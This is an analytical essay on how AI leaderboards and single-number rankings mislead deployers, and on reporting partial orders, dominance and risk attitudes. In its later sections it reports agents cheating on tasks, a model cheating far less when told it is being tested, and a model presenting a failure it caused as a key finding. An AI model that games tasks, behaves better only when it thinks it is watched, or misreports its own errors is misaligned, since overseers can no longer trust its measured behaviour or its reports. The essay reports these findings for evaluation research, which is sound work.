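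Counting reversals also misses some incomparable pairs. Suppose one model scores 50, 50, 80, 80 and 80 on five equally common tasks, and another scores 45, 70, 70, 70 and 80. The first has the higher mean and worst score, but the second has the higher average over the worst two-fifths, 57.5 against 50, so neither second-order dominates the other. A leaderboard that showed the mean and the worst fifth would put the first model ahead on both, so there would be no reversal to count.

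## Do single-number rankings mislead the people who deploy models?

A deployer who takes the top model on a leaderboard may choose badly for four different reasons. The sample of tasks may have favoured that model by luck, the ranking may average over users who want different things, the weights on each test may not match the deployer's needs, or the summary may assume a risk attitude that the deployer doesn't share. In the running example, D's true mean is 4 points above A's, and each reason can still lead to the wrong choice between them:

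| Reason | How it leads to a wrong choice | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | On 25 random tasks, A has the higher mean about 18% of the time, so a risk-neutral deployer may take A | More tasks |
| Averaging over users | If Task 1 makes up 30% of a deployer's work, A is worth 70.5 and D 69 | Separate results for each kind of user or work |
| Weights | If a deployer subtracts 5 points for each cent of price, A is worth 57 and D 56 | The deployer's own weights |
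| Risk attitude | If a deployer subtracts 2 extra points for each point below 50, A is worth 72 and D 64 | A ranking for that attitude, or a partial order |

The reasons also differ in how much harm they can do. Noise mostly misorders models whose true scores are close, so the risk-neutral deployer who wrongly takes A loses only 4 points. The loss from a mismatch in risk attitude has no such limit. A deployer who takes D loses 8 points if they subtract 2 extra points below the pass mark, and 56 points if they subtract 10.

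### Luck at the top of the ranking

The highest score on a leaderboard usually overstates the model's ability, because sorting by noisy scores favours models that were lucky as well as good. This effect is called the winner's curse. Suppose ten models would each pass 70% of all possible tasks, and a benchmark tests each one on its own random sample of 500. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the highest of the ten will average about 73%, even though the models are equally good. The overstatement is smaller when all the models answer the same tasks, because their luck is partly shared.

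In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated how much a benchmark overstates the winning model's performance. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, ranked the models on that set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to account for the smaller set. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, each draw contains 268 tasks and the average excess is multiplied by 0.73. The more common method draws 500 tasks each time, allowing repeats, but it can fail when the leading models are nearly tied.

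Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering on 500 tasks. In February 2026 it ranked 173 entries, and two tied for first place at 79.2%. They estimate that the top score was overstated by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. When they re-ranked the entries on resampled tasks, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26.4% of the time. When they used intervals that hold 80% of each entry's resampled ranks, 13 entries shared the top tier. With 99% intervals, 29 did.

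Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was overstated by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, and in 12 of them several models shared the top tier. The largest overstatement was on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored the winners on the other half. Correcting for the overstatement cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

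This is good evidence that leaderboards overstate both the winner's score and the certainty of its lead, but weaker evidence that deployers choose badly as a result. The first seven entries on SWE-bench Verified lie within 2.4 points of each other, so a deployer who picks the wrong one probably loses little on this measure. Each entry also combines a model with the software that runs it as an agent. Both leaders use Claude 4.5 Opus, and so does an entry 2.4 points lower, so the top of the table reflects the agent software as much as the model. Noise matters more to a deployer who pays extra for first place or passes over a cheaper model in the same tier.

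Replacing the mean with a tail average would probably make the problem worse. The worst 5% of 500 tasks is only 25 tasks, so luck would have more influence on which model ranks first.

### Users who want different things

A ranking can be accurate on average and wrong for a particular group. Suppose 80% of voters write in English and prefer model P to model Q by 60% to 40%, while the other 20% write in Arabic and prefer Q by 70% to 30%. P wins 54% of all votes. A company in Cairo that picks P gets the model that 70% of its customers like less, and collecting more votes in the same proportions won't change the ranking.

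In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, from conversations in 116 languages. Grok 4 came third overall but last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. The top five models' ranks within single language families differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average.

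Chance must explain part of this. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, which gives each of the 52 models about two comparisons. In Italian creative writing, voters had compared one of Meta's models with one of OpenAI's, and another of OpenAI's with one of Amazon's, but had not compared models from one pair with models from the other. The fitted ranking still put all four in order. However, the scores of the best and worst models were further apart in rankings for a single language than in rankings of random groups of votes. If the random groups were equally small, this suggests that voters who share a language agree more with each other.

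One of the study's headline figures, the share of votes that cancel, doesn't show that users fall into groups with different tastes. A vote cancels when another voter chose the opposite model from the same pair. The share is nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72.28% in the main text. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the main text's figure is safer to quote because the text defines what it counts. If 72% of votes cancel, the more popular model in each pair wins about 64% of the votes on average. That could also happen if everyone had the same tastes and the less popular model gave the better answer about a third of the time.

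Moondra and colleagues also write that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 53%. This figure comes from a 50-point gap between first and 50th place on Arena's website in May 2026, not from the votes they analysed. On the usual scale, a 50-point gap gives the leader 57% of votes. In the data they analysed, first and 50th place are 268 points apart, which implies 82% on the usual scale and 66% by the paper's own conversion table. Even if the true rate were 53%, it would be easy to distinguish from 50% with several thousand votes on a pair.

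The last headline figure is that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, while the single global ranking covers 21%. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winning model a high enough probability of winning, such as 65%. The set of five covers a vote if any one of them does, which is easy to achieve. If five unrelated rankings assigned confident probabilities at random, at least one would favour the winner in 31 votes out of 32, or 97%. One of the selected sets contained rankings from Thai conversations, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian questions about specialist knowledge, any of which could cover an English vote.

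A fairer test would fit a ranking to some of the votes in each language and use it to predict the rest. Moondra and colleagues used the same votes to fit their rankings and to test them, so the coverage figures don't show that five rankings would serve a deployer's customers better than one. The results by language are still a good reason for a deployer to test models in the language its customers use.

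### Weights that someone else chose

Averaging ranks can make the order of two models depend on whether a third is included, as it did in most of the exam subjects that Gordienko and colleagues studied. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models on accuracy, speed and brevity combined, ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. A deployer who would never consider Llama 2 has no reason to change their mind about the other two.

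Majority voting avoids this problem but can produce circles, which Gordienko and colleagues found in 51 subjects by searching through combinations of metrics. Circles are much rarer in a typical comparison. Across 3,486 combinations of models and metrics in all 57 subjects, majority voting gave a consistent order 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The choice of metrics made a large difference when they voted in threes:

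| Metrics that vote | Comparisons with a consistent order |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

Besides the arrangement of models along a line, Gordienko and colleagues describe two other conditions that guarantee a consistent order. In one, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks all of one group above all of the other, although metrics may disagree about which group is better. In the other, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models. At least one of the three conditions held in every subject for 46.5% of the combinations. The order can be consistent even when none of the conditions holds. On OpenML, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of them, yet 40 produced a consistent order, and on another 21 a single model beat all the others.

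A consistent ranking can still be wrong for a deployer. The accuracy metrics in this study differ mainly in how strictly they match the expected answer, so they nearly always agree. When two of them agree, they outvote speed, however much a deployer cares about it. Majority voting doesn't require numerical weights, but whoever chooses the metrics still determines how much each concern counts.

A current index shows how much this can matter to a buyer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits a single ability score to each model from its results on many benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks this index down by subject:

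| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

A software company that relied on the overall score would choose the model that is worse at software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report a similar pattern for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first on their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but they judged it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. That selection may suit readers who follow the progress of leading models, but it doesn't help a city council.

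### A lead on the index, a tie at work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards they expect of people. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 65%, although Lee's figures put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead on the index. A model can therefore lead on the index without doing better at real work.

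The test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points, so the models could tie even if the real difference between them were 10 points or more. All the tasks come from one organization, which needs research plans, graphics and short articles. The index gives no special weight to that kind of work, which may be one reason its ranking didn't carry over to the test.

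The score for work also depends on an assumption about how much failure matters. It is the share of items on a grading list that a model's output satisfies, and Hong and colleagues stress that "a 65% score is still a failed task". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer versions and found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for employees. A higher score that still falls short of that standard doesn't help an employer who can use only finished work, but it may be very valuable to an editor who repairs drafts. The failures partly reflect how Epoch chose its tasks, since it had dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually completed acceptably.

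An average over a grading list can also hide a serious mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A client who published that finding might have been better off without the report.

The other evidence on hidden risk attitudes is indirect. Rankings by mean and by tail average rarely conflict unless the models have similar means, and a single net score can hide how often a model guesses. A single-number ranking can therefore be wrong for a cautious deployer. The number of deployers it is wrong for depends on their risk attitudes, which none of these studies measured.

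### The case for a single ranking

The best argument for a single ranking is that it predicts results on tests not used to build it. Lin and Lin tested this with their collection of developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations. They withheld whole families of related benchmarks, fitted one ordering of the models to the rest, and compared it with the order on each withheld benchmark. The rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.80 or 0.84, depending on how many scores they required for each model.

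Using more benchmarks helped. An ordering based on ten selected benchmarks reached 0.77 and 0.80 on the same two groups of models. But not all developers test models the same way. When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in test settings, the benefit shrank to 0.02 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These correlations mean that benchmarks share much information, and a deployer who knows nothing else should prefer a model near the top of a broad index to one near the bottom. The correlations are less reassuring about close choices. If ability and scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.84 means that ranking by ability and ranking by score put about 82% of pairs in the same order. The other 18% are probably concentrated among models of similar ability, the models a deployer is likely to choose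 between.

The common order is also much weaker in some collections of tests. Even with all the available evidence, the correlation on BIG-bench, an older collection of varied language tasks, was only 0.25, which corresponds to agreement on about 58% of pairs. This result comes from 30 configurations from three families of older models, so it may be weak evidence about current ones.

Lin and Lin used 14 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis to test a version of their method that also accounts for what each benchmark tests. Its predictions of how models would rank on a withheld benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ranks, but this fell to 0.48 once they removed each model's general level of performance. An index is therefore a good guide to which models are strong but a poor guide to what each strong model is best at. It is even less informative about rare failures, because the scores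 being predicted are averages.

### What deployers do with rankings

All of this concerns how rankings could mislead someone who relied on them. Xu and colleagues write that organizations use benchmark rankings to choose models, but didn't study how organizations make those choices.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of language models for government use in Dutch, reports interviews with 18 data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers at the City of Amsterdam. The interviewees struggled to tell what a benchmark score would mean for their own projects, and even technical staff didn't know common tests such as MMLU. They said raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model. They would then pass over models that might do equally well in practice and fit the city's values better.

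If these staff have judged themselves correctly, they would treat a small lead as a real difference and ignore anything the score leaves out, which are two of the mistakes in the opening table. Some teams wanted politicians to give more guidance on choosing models for sensitive projects. That is reasonable, because better measurement can't settle a disagreement about values.

Hardy and colleagues interviewed practitioners for *More than Marketing?* (2024). They coded 18 instances of using benchmarks to compare two models in a standardized way, but only three of using them to decide whether a model suits a particular use. The counts may depend on what the interviewers asked, but they suggest that comparing models and choosing one to deploy are separate steps for many people.

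Other people hardly use leaderboards. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*, five of whom had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and one put the share of that advice at 90%. They generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. They most wanted leaderboards to add cost, which seven of the eight mentioned.

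The interviews count against the assumption that people simply choose the top-ranked model. Sadeghi and colleagues found that habits varied by field, and that specialists in language processing were under the most pressure to compare their work with the leading models. But the interviewees were a small group from one university department and its contacts, so they can't represent companies or hospitals. Relying on colleagues also doesn't protect anyone from a misleading ranking, since the colleagues may have consulted one.

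None of these studies measured whether a ranking led deployers to choose a worse model or caused them a loss. The Amsterdam interviews come closest, but they record only what staff expect they would do. To measure this, researchers could give some deployers a ranking and others the full score distributions, let each group choose a model, and compare the chosen models on the deployers' own tasks, using each deployer's judgement of how bad each failure is.

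## How can a comparison with no winner be reported honestly?

Full score distributions contain everything that a single ranking leaves out, but few deployers have time to compare the curves for every pair of models, so they need a summary. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked, and the summary has to show these pairs somehow. A tie mark or a blank space could mean that the models are equal, that there is too little data, or that reasonable evaluators disagree, and a deployer should respond differently in each case.

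### Results that look like a tie

Two models are equal if every admissible evaluator is indifferent between them. This is certain when the models produce identical results, as seven agents did when Zhang and colleagues gave them fixed code for retries and duplicates. A sample of scores can't prove exact equality, but it can show that any difference is smaller than some margin, such as one point.

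By contrast, the comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the test of factual knowledge is unresolved because there is too little data, and models A and D are incomparable because evaluators disagree about how much risk matters.

| Result | Effect of running more tasks | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Confirms that any difference is small | Choose by price or convenience |
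| Unresolved | Narrows the possible verdicts | Run more tasks, or accept that the choice is partly a guess |
| Incomparable | Locates the switching point more precisely | Decide how much bad outcomes matter |

A small improvement to one model can show whether two models are equal or incomparable. If A and D were equal, adding one point to each of A's scores would make A better. But A would then average 73 against D's 76, so a risk-neutral evaluator would still choose D, and the hospital would still choose A.

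Some comparisons are only partly resolved. The data may show that at least one evaluator prefers D without showing whether anyone prefers A. The report should then state that A doesn't dominate D and that D may dominate A, because calling the comparison "unresolved" would leave out the first of these findings.

### What confidence intervals express

Leaderboards often use tiers or rank intervals to show that their order is uncertain. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate the range of places each model could hold on a task by comparing its mean score with every other model's and correcting for the number of comparisons. If 5 of 44 models are significantly better than a given model and 30 are significantly worse, its place is between 6th and 14th. The ranges of 15 language models overlapped almost completely on abstract algebra questions, but the same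 models formed distinct groups on high school macroeconomics.

These ranges reflect only a lack of data. In the running example, 1,000 random tasks would almost certainly shrink each range to a single place, with D first, A second, C third and B fourth. The chart would look settled because every comparison in it uses the mean, but the hospital would still have just as much reason to prefer A.

Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate a range for a model's place on a new task. Adding tasks doesn't narrow this range, because a model's place differs from one task to another. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, the methods CAT and RealMLP had identical ranges for different reasons. CAT's place was uncertain on most datasets, whereas RealMLP's was clear on some and uncertain on others. Readers could also mistake the ranges for 95% intervals, but the method guarantees only that they contain the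 model's place on a new task at least 45% of the time.

Neither range shows whether evaluators disagree about risk or about metrics. For a benchmark with several metrics, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend first merging them into one score, which fixes the trade-off before the ranges are calculated. Their method is still better than ordinary resampling at showing a lack of data. In their simulations, when some models were exactly equal, ranges from resampling contained the true places 66% of the time, compared with 98% for theirs.

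### Identified-first evaluation

A report can show disagreement between evaluators by stating which of them count and then checking whether they all agree. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this identified-first evaluation, because it starts by asking whether the stated assumptions identify a winner. It has four steps:

1. Declare the metrics and all the weightings of them that count as reasonable.
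2. Calculate the lowest and highest possible difference between the two options.
3. Name a winner only if both differences have the same sign.
4. If the situation requires a winner anyway, add a premise that narrows the weightings, state it, and recalculate.

In their example, two answers explain how to reach a campus. The first passes the first two of four criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The second passes the other two by recommending one way and using at most 12 words. If the first two criteria carry 35% of the weight each and the others 15% each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. The difference in scores runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so a rubric that allows both weightings doesn't determine a winner.

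Pan and colleagues proved that admitting more weightings can remove a verdict but never reverse it. They also proved that no other rule can produce more winners without contradicting at least one admissible weighting.

They vary the weights on metrics, but the same rule works for a set of utility functions. The difference to calculate is then E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] for every admissible u. For the evaluator who subtracts k extra points for each point below 50, D's lead over A is 4 − 6k:

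| Declared range of k | D's lead over A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 1 to 4 | D |
| 0 to 2 | −8 to 4 | None |
| 1 to 2 | −8 to −2 | A |

Moving from the second row to the third requires assuming that a point below 50 counts at least twice as much as a point above it. A report that names A as the winner should state that assumption.

Evaluators who are not risk-seeking can each use different units for utility, so the size of a utility difference means little for the class as a whole. Tail averages avoid this problem because they are in points, and the lowest and highest leads in tail average are enough to determine the whole class's verdict. For example, A's lead over D ranges from −4 to 40 points.

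Pan and colleagues' rule needs one adjustment before it can report dominance. An evaluator who cares only about scores above 90 is indifferent between A and B, so A's lowest lead over B is zero and the rule would give no verdict. They had the same problem with weightings that give no weight to the metrics on which an option leads, and one of their solutions is to give every metric some weight. For dominance, a simpler solution is to accept a lowest lead of zero as long as the highest lead is above zero.

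### When a judge supplies the missing premise

Language models increasingly judge other models' answers, so Pan and colleagues tested whether these judges withhold a verdict when the rubric doesn't determine one. The team generated pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as additions and unit conversions. Each answer passed or failed on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main experiment, the judges saw only which answer was ahead on each criterion. The team instructed them to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

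Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every case of dominance or equality correctly. In the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion", although many of the verdicts don't seem to reflect any consistent value. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, 577 of the 2,233 original verdicts, about a quarter, still favoured the same answer. All 577 followed the majority of the criteria, although the instructions had banned deciding by majority.

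Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three open-weight models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, had to work from the full text of the answers and broke the rule in none of 400 judgements.

When the instructions left the trade-offs open, however, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 conflicts and gave no premise for 119 of them, or 29.8% of all 400. The required output format also changed, so the wording of the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Naming a winner is a fair response to a request for one, but omitting the premise is a problem because readers can't tell whether the rubric or the judge decided the comparison.

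*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) found a similar tendency in four older models. The models were given a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the question, they almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise such cases, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to give that answer when the information was sufficient. A publisher should therefore have an ordinary program calculate the verdicts and check any summary of them that a language model writes.

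### What an added premise costs

Pan and colleagues also measured how often verdicts match people's choices. They used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two AI systems on four criteria (task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety) and then chose an overall winner. In 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, one system was rated at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The person's overall choice contradicted this verdict only 0.9% of the time.

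They then added the premise that each criterion deserves between 20% and 40% of the weight, so that any three together outweigh the fourth. The premise decided another 2.5% of the comparisons, and the person's choice contradicted 3.9% of these new verdicts. The added premise was less reliable than dominance, and reporting only the combined error rate of just under 1% would have hidden this.

A second version of the premise allowed safety up to 55% of the weight, so it gave no verdict when safety alone opposed the other three criteria. Subtracting the published counts shows that people sided with safety in 6.2% of those cases (14 of 225). When a different criterion alone opposed the rest, people sided with it in 2.8% of cases (14 of 498). People seem more willing to let safety outweigh the other three criteria than to let another single criterion do so, though in most cases they still didn't.

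The source of the scores mattered much more than the premise. In another collection, MultiPref, four people rated each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues found that the dominance verdict contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it was based on that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it was based on the average ratings of the other three people. A dominance verdict can follow correctly from the scores and still be wrong for a reader who would have graded the answers differently, so a report should state who graded them.

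### A one-page report on the four models

The page for models A to D starts with the choices that someone must make before calculating anything:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Five kinds, equally common and interchangeable |
| Outcome scale | A grader's marks from 0 to 100 |
| Admissible risk attitudes | Everyone who prefers higher scores and is not risk-seeking on this scale |
| Left out | Price, and which tasks each model fails |
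| Data | Exact scores, so no pair is unresolved |

The next table gives the verdicts. Its second column shows the first model's lowest and highest lead in tail average, as the tail widens from the worst tasks alone to all tasks. Each switching point is how much a point below the pass mark of 50 must be worth, relative to a point above it, for the preference to reverse.

| Pair | First model's lead | Verdict | Switching point | Better below it | Better above it |
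|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 to 10 | A dominates | none | A | A |
| A, C | 2 to 20 | A dominates | none | A | A |
| A, D | −4 to 40 | Incomparable | 1.7 | D | A |
| B, C | −4 to 10 | Incomparable | 3.0 | C | B |
| B, D | −10 to 30 | Incomparable | 2.7 | D | B |
| C, D | −6.7 to 20 | Incomparable | 2.5 | D | C |

The order diagram has a line from each model down to every model it dominates:

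```
    A        D
   / \
  B   C
```

The undominated set is {A, D}. D's height on the page does not indicate its rank, so the caption should state that A and D are not tied for first.

The ranges matter as much as the verdicts because "incomparable" covers both B and C, whose largest difference in either direction is 10 points, and A and D, where D can fall 40 points behind. If the scores came from a sample of tasks, the page would also give the number of tasks, a confidence interval for each end of every range, and an upper limit on the rate of failures too rare to have appeared in the sample.

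### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

The same layout works for two current models and two metrics. In Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a cheating rate, which is the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Astra's rate is 0.8%, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives Fable's as 4.1%.

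| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome scales | Share of grading items satisfied in Epoch AI's tasks; share of runs with cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios |
| Admissible evaluators | Everyone who prefers better work and less cheating |
| Leads | Fable by 17 points on work; Astra by 3.3 points on cheating |
| Verdict on the averages | Incomparable |
| Undominated set | Both |
| Switching point | 5.2 points of work for each point of cheating |

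An evaluator who would give up more than 5.2 points of work quality to reduce the cheating rate by one percentage point should choose Astra. This threshold assumes a constant rate of exchange between quality and cheating, an assumption that a company that dismisses any agent it catches cheating would not accept.

The verdict also depends on both leads being real, which the data may not establish. Faisal reports that the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same cheating rate as Fable, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If Fable has a similar interval, and it is a 95% confidence interval, Astra's lead on cheating is about two standard errors, ignoring uncertainty in Astra's own rate. The switching point could then lie anywhere from about 2.4 to 42. The 17-point lead on work may be no firmer. It is slightly under two standard errors if the standard error is about 9 points, which is plausible for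 Epoch AI's earlier test. The page should therefore read "incomparable on the published averages, but not yet beyond doubt".

Both metrics are also averages, so the comparison leaves out how risk is distributed within each one. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Fable's 4.1% could come almost entirely from one scenario or be spread across all of them. A deployer whose work resembles the worst scenario needs to know how these rates are distributed across scenarios.

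Fable and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's benchmark, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different benchmark Fable cheats in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, telling Fable that it was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%. If Fable behaves better when it recognises a test, measured rates could understate how often it cheats in real work. The post describes these findings as very tentative, but they are reason enough to name on the page the set of scenarios behind the 4.1% figure and to avoid calling it Fable's general cheating rate.

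### Objections to withholding a verdict

Many readers want one number. The staff interviewed in Amsterdam expected raw scores to draw them towards the top model, and a busy manager may read nothing else on the page. A publisher can print each score with the assumption behind it: "A 72, D 64, if a point below 50 is worth three times a point above it; D leads if it is worth less than 1.7 times." This is about as short as a leaderboard entry with a confidence interval, and readers who reject the assumption can see when the order changes. But whoever chooses the default assumption will influence most readers, so the number shouldn't replace the rest of the page.

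Some readers may also take "incomparable" to mean "equally good", or "unresolved" to mean "no difference". A publisher can check for these misreadings by asking a few readers which unranked pairs more testing could settle (for models A to D, the correct answer is none).

A second complaint is that a wide class of evaluators ranks almost nothing. In the running example this is largely true, but adding premises one at a time shows how much each of them contributes:

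| Who counts | Pairs ranked | Undominated models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who prefers higher scores | 1 of 6 | A, C, D |
| Everyone who is also not risk-seeking | 2 of 6 | A, D |
| Those for whom a point below 50 is worth at least 2 points above it | 3 of 6 | A |
| Those for whom it is worth at least 3 | 6 of 6 | A |
| Those for whom it is worth between 1 and 1.5 | 6 of 6 | D |

The last three rows also assume that all points on the same side of 50 are worth the same. The last two rows each give a complete ranking, but with different winners. A publisher who wants a complete ranking has to choose between them on grounds other than the scores.

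Wide classes also do better on some real data. Dominance on four criteria decided 78% of the HUMAINE comparisons, and dominance can also separate leading models. Gray Swan reports a lower cheating rate for Astra than for Google's Gemini 4 Neon (0.8% against 8.0%). Attempts to get help with chemical weapons (1.4% against 5.7%) and biological weapons (2.9% against 6.2%) also succeeded less often with Astra. No weighting of these three averages could put Neon ahead.

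The most serious objection is that a vendor can use the word "incomparable" to hide a bad result. D's vendor could truthfully call D incomparable with A and leave out its 40-point deficit on the worst fifth of tasks. C's vendor has even more options, because C returns to the undominated set if the comparison includes risk-seeking evaluators or takes price into account. C costs 2 cents per task and A costs 3. A vendor can nearly always find some metric on which its model leads.

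Ordinary rankings allow the same kind of selection, since D's vendor could publish only the means. The page makes such selection easier to detect, provided it gives the range of leads for every pair and names the evaluators who would prefer each model. The publisher should also fix the metrics and the admissible evaluators before seeing any results, and explain any later additions. Independent testing helps, though independence can be partial. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

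The verdict "unresolved" is even easier to exploit, because a vendor can keep a comparison unresolved by running very few trials. A model that completes 20 trials without a serious failure could still fail seriously in up to 14% of trials, at 95% confidence. Printing that upper limit next to the verdict gives the vendor a reason to run more trials.

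## How can a deployer choose when no model dominates?

A deployer who is not risk-seeking can drop models B and C but still has to choose between A, which never scores below 60, and D, which averages 4 points more. The strongest argument for D is that a deployed model handles many tasks, so its good and bad results average out. A deployer who cares about the total may therefore be able to disregard D's bad results.

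### What repetition does to the comparison

Suppose that scores add up and that tasks are independent. A single score has a variance of 56 for A and 824 for D. Over 100 tasks, the totals are:

| Model | Mean total | Variance | Standard deviation | Worst possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,200 | 5,600 | 74.8 | 6,000 |
| D | 7,600 | 82,400 | 287.1 | 2,000 |

D leads by 400 points on average. If each model gets its own random tasks, the lead has a variance of 88,000 and a standard deviation of 297, so a lead of zero is 1.35 standard deviations below the average. Under a normal approximation, D has the higher total with probability 0.91. If both models get the same 100 tasks, some of the variation cancels and the probability rises to 0.96.

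The violation ratio improves even more, from 0.40 for one task to about 0.006 for 100. At any rank, the quantiles of the two totals differ by 400 + (287.1 − 74.8)z, where z is the standard normal quantile at that rank. D is behind only where z is below −1.885, which is the lowest 3% of ranks. The area against D is 212.2 × [φ(1.885) − 1.885 × (1 − Φ(1.885))], where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. This is about 2.4, compared with 402.4 in D's favour, and dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of 0.006. D is then at least as good for everyone who values no point of the total more than about 165 times as much as any other.

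Strict dominance still fails, because D's worst possible total is 4,000 points lower than A's. The chance that all 100 tasks are of the first kind is about 1 in 10^70, but adding more tasks never makes it zero. For other pairs of options, repetition can eventually produce first-order dominance. *Stochastic domination for iterated convolutions and catalytic majorization* (2007) reports examples in which the number of repetitions needed is arbitrarily large.

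Adding an independent risk to both options can create first-order dominance where repetition can't. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that if the risk is large enough, the option with the higher mean can dominate. For a single task with D or A, double-exponential noise with a standard deviation of at least 152 points is enough. Very low totals then come mostly from the noise, whichever model the deployer chose. Normally distributed noise is never enough, because its tails are too thin. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) concludes that, under enough background uncertainty of the right kind, anyone who respects first-order dominance must rank simple options almost as a risk-neutral person would. This may apply to a company for which the model is a small part of a volatile business, provided that good luck elsewhere makes up for a bad answer.

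### Samuelson's objection and the replies

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson attacked the idea that taking a bet many times makes it safer. He had offered colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One refused a single bet but was willing to take 100, because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead.

Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility, and would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth that 100 such bets could reach, must also refuse the series of 100. Such a person would refuse the last bet whatever had happened before it, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Likewise, an evaluator who would choose A for the next task whatever the total so far must also choose A for all 100 tasks.

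If an evaluator has an exponential utility function, the value of an extra point falls by a fixed percentage with every ten points already scored. When that percentage is more than about 9, the evaluator prefers A whether there is one task, 100 or a million.

Samuelson also rejected the probability of coming out ahead as a reason to accept a gamble. That probability ignores the size of gains and losses, and always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off can produce circular preferences. D's 0.91 probability of coming out ahead is therefore a weak argument by itself. D already beats A on four of the five tasks, and that wasn't enough to decide between them.

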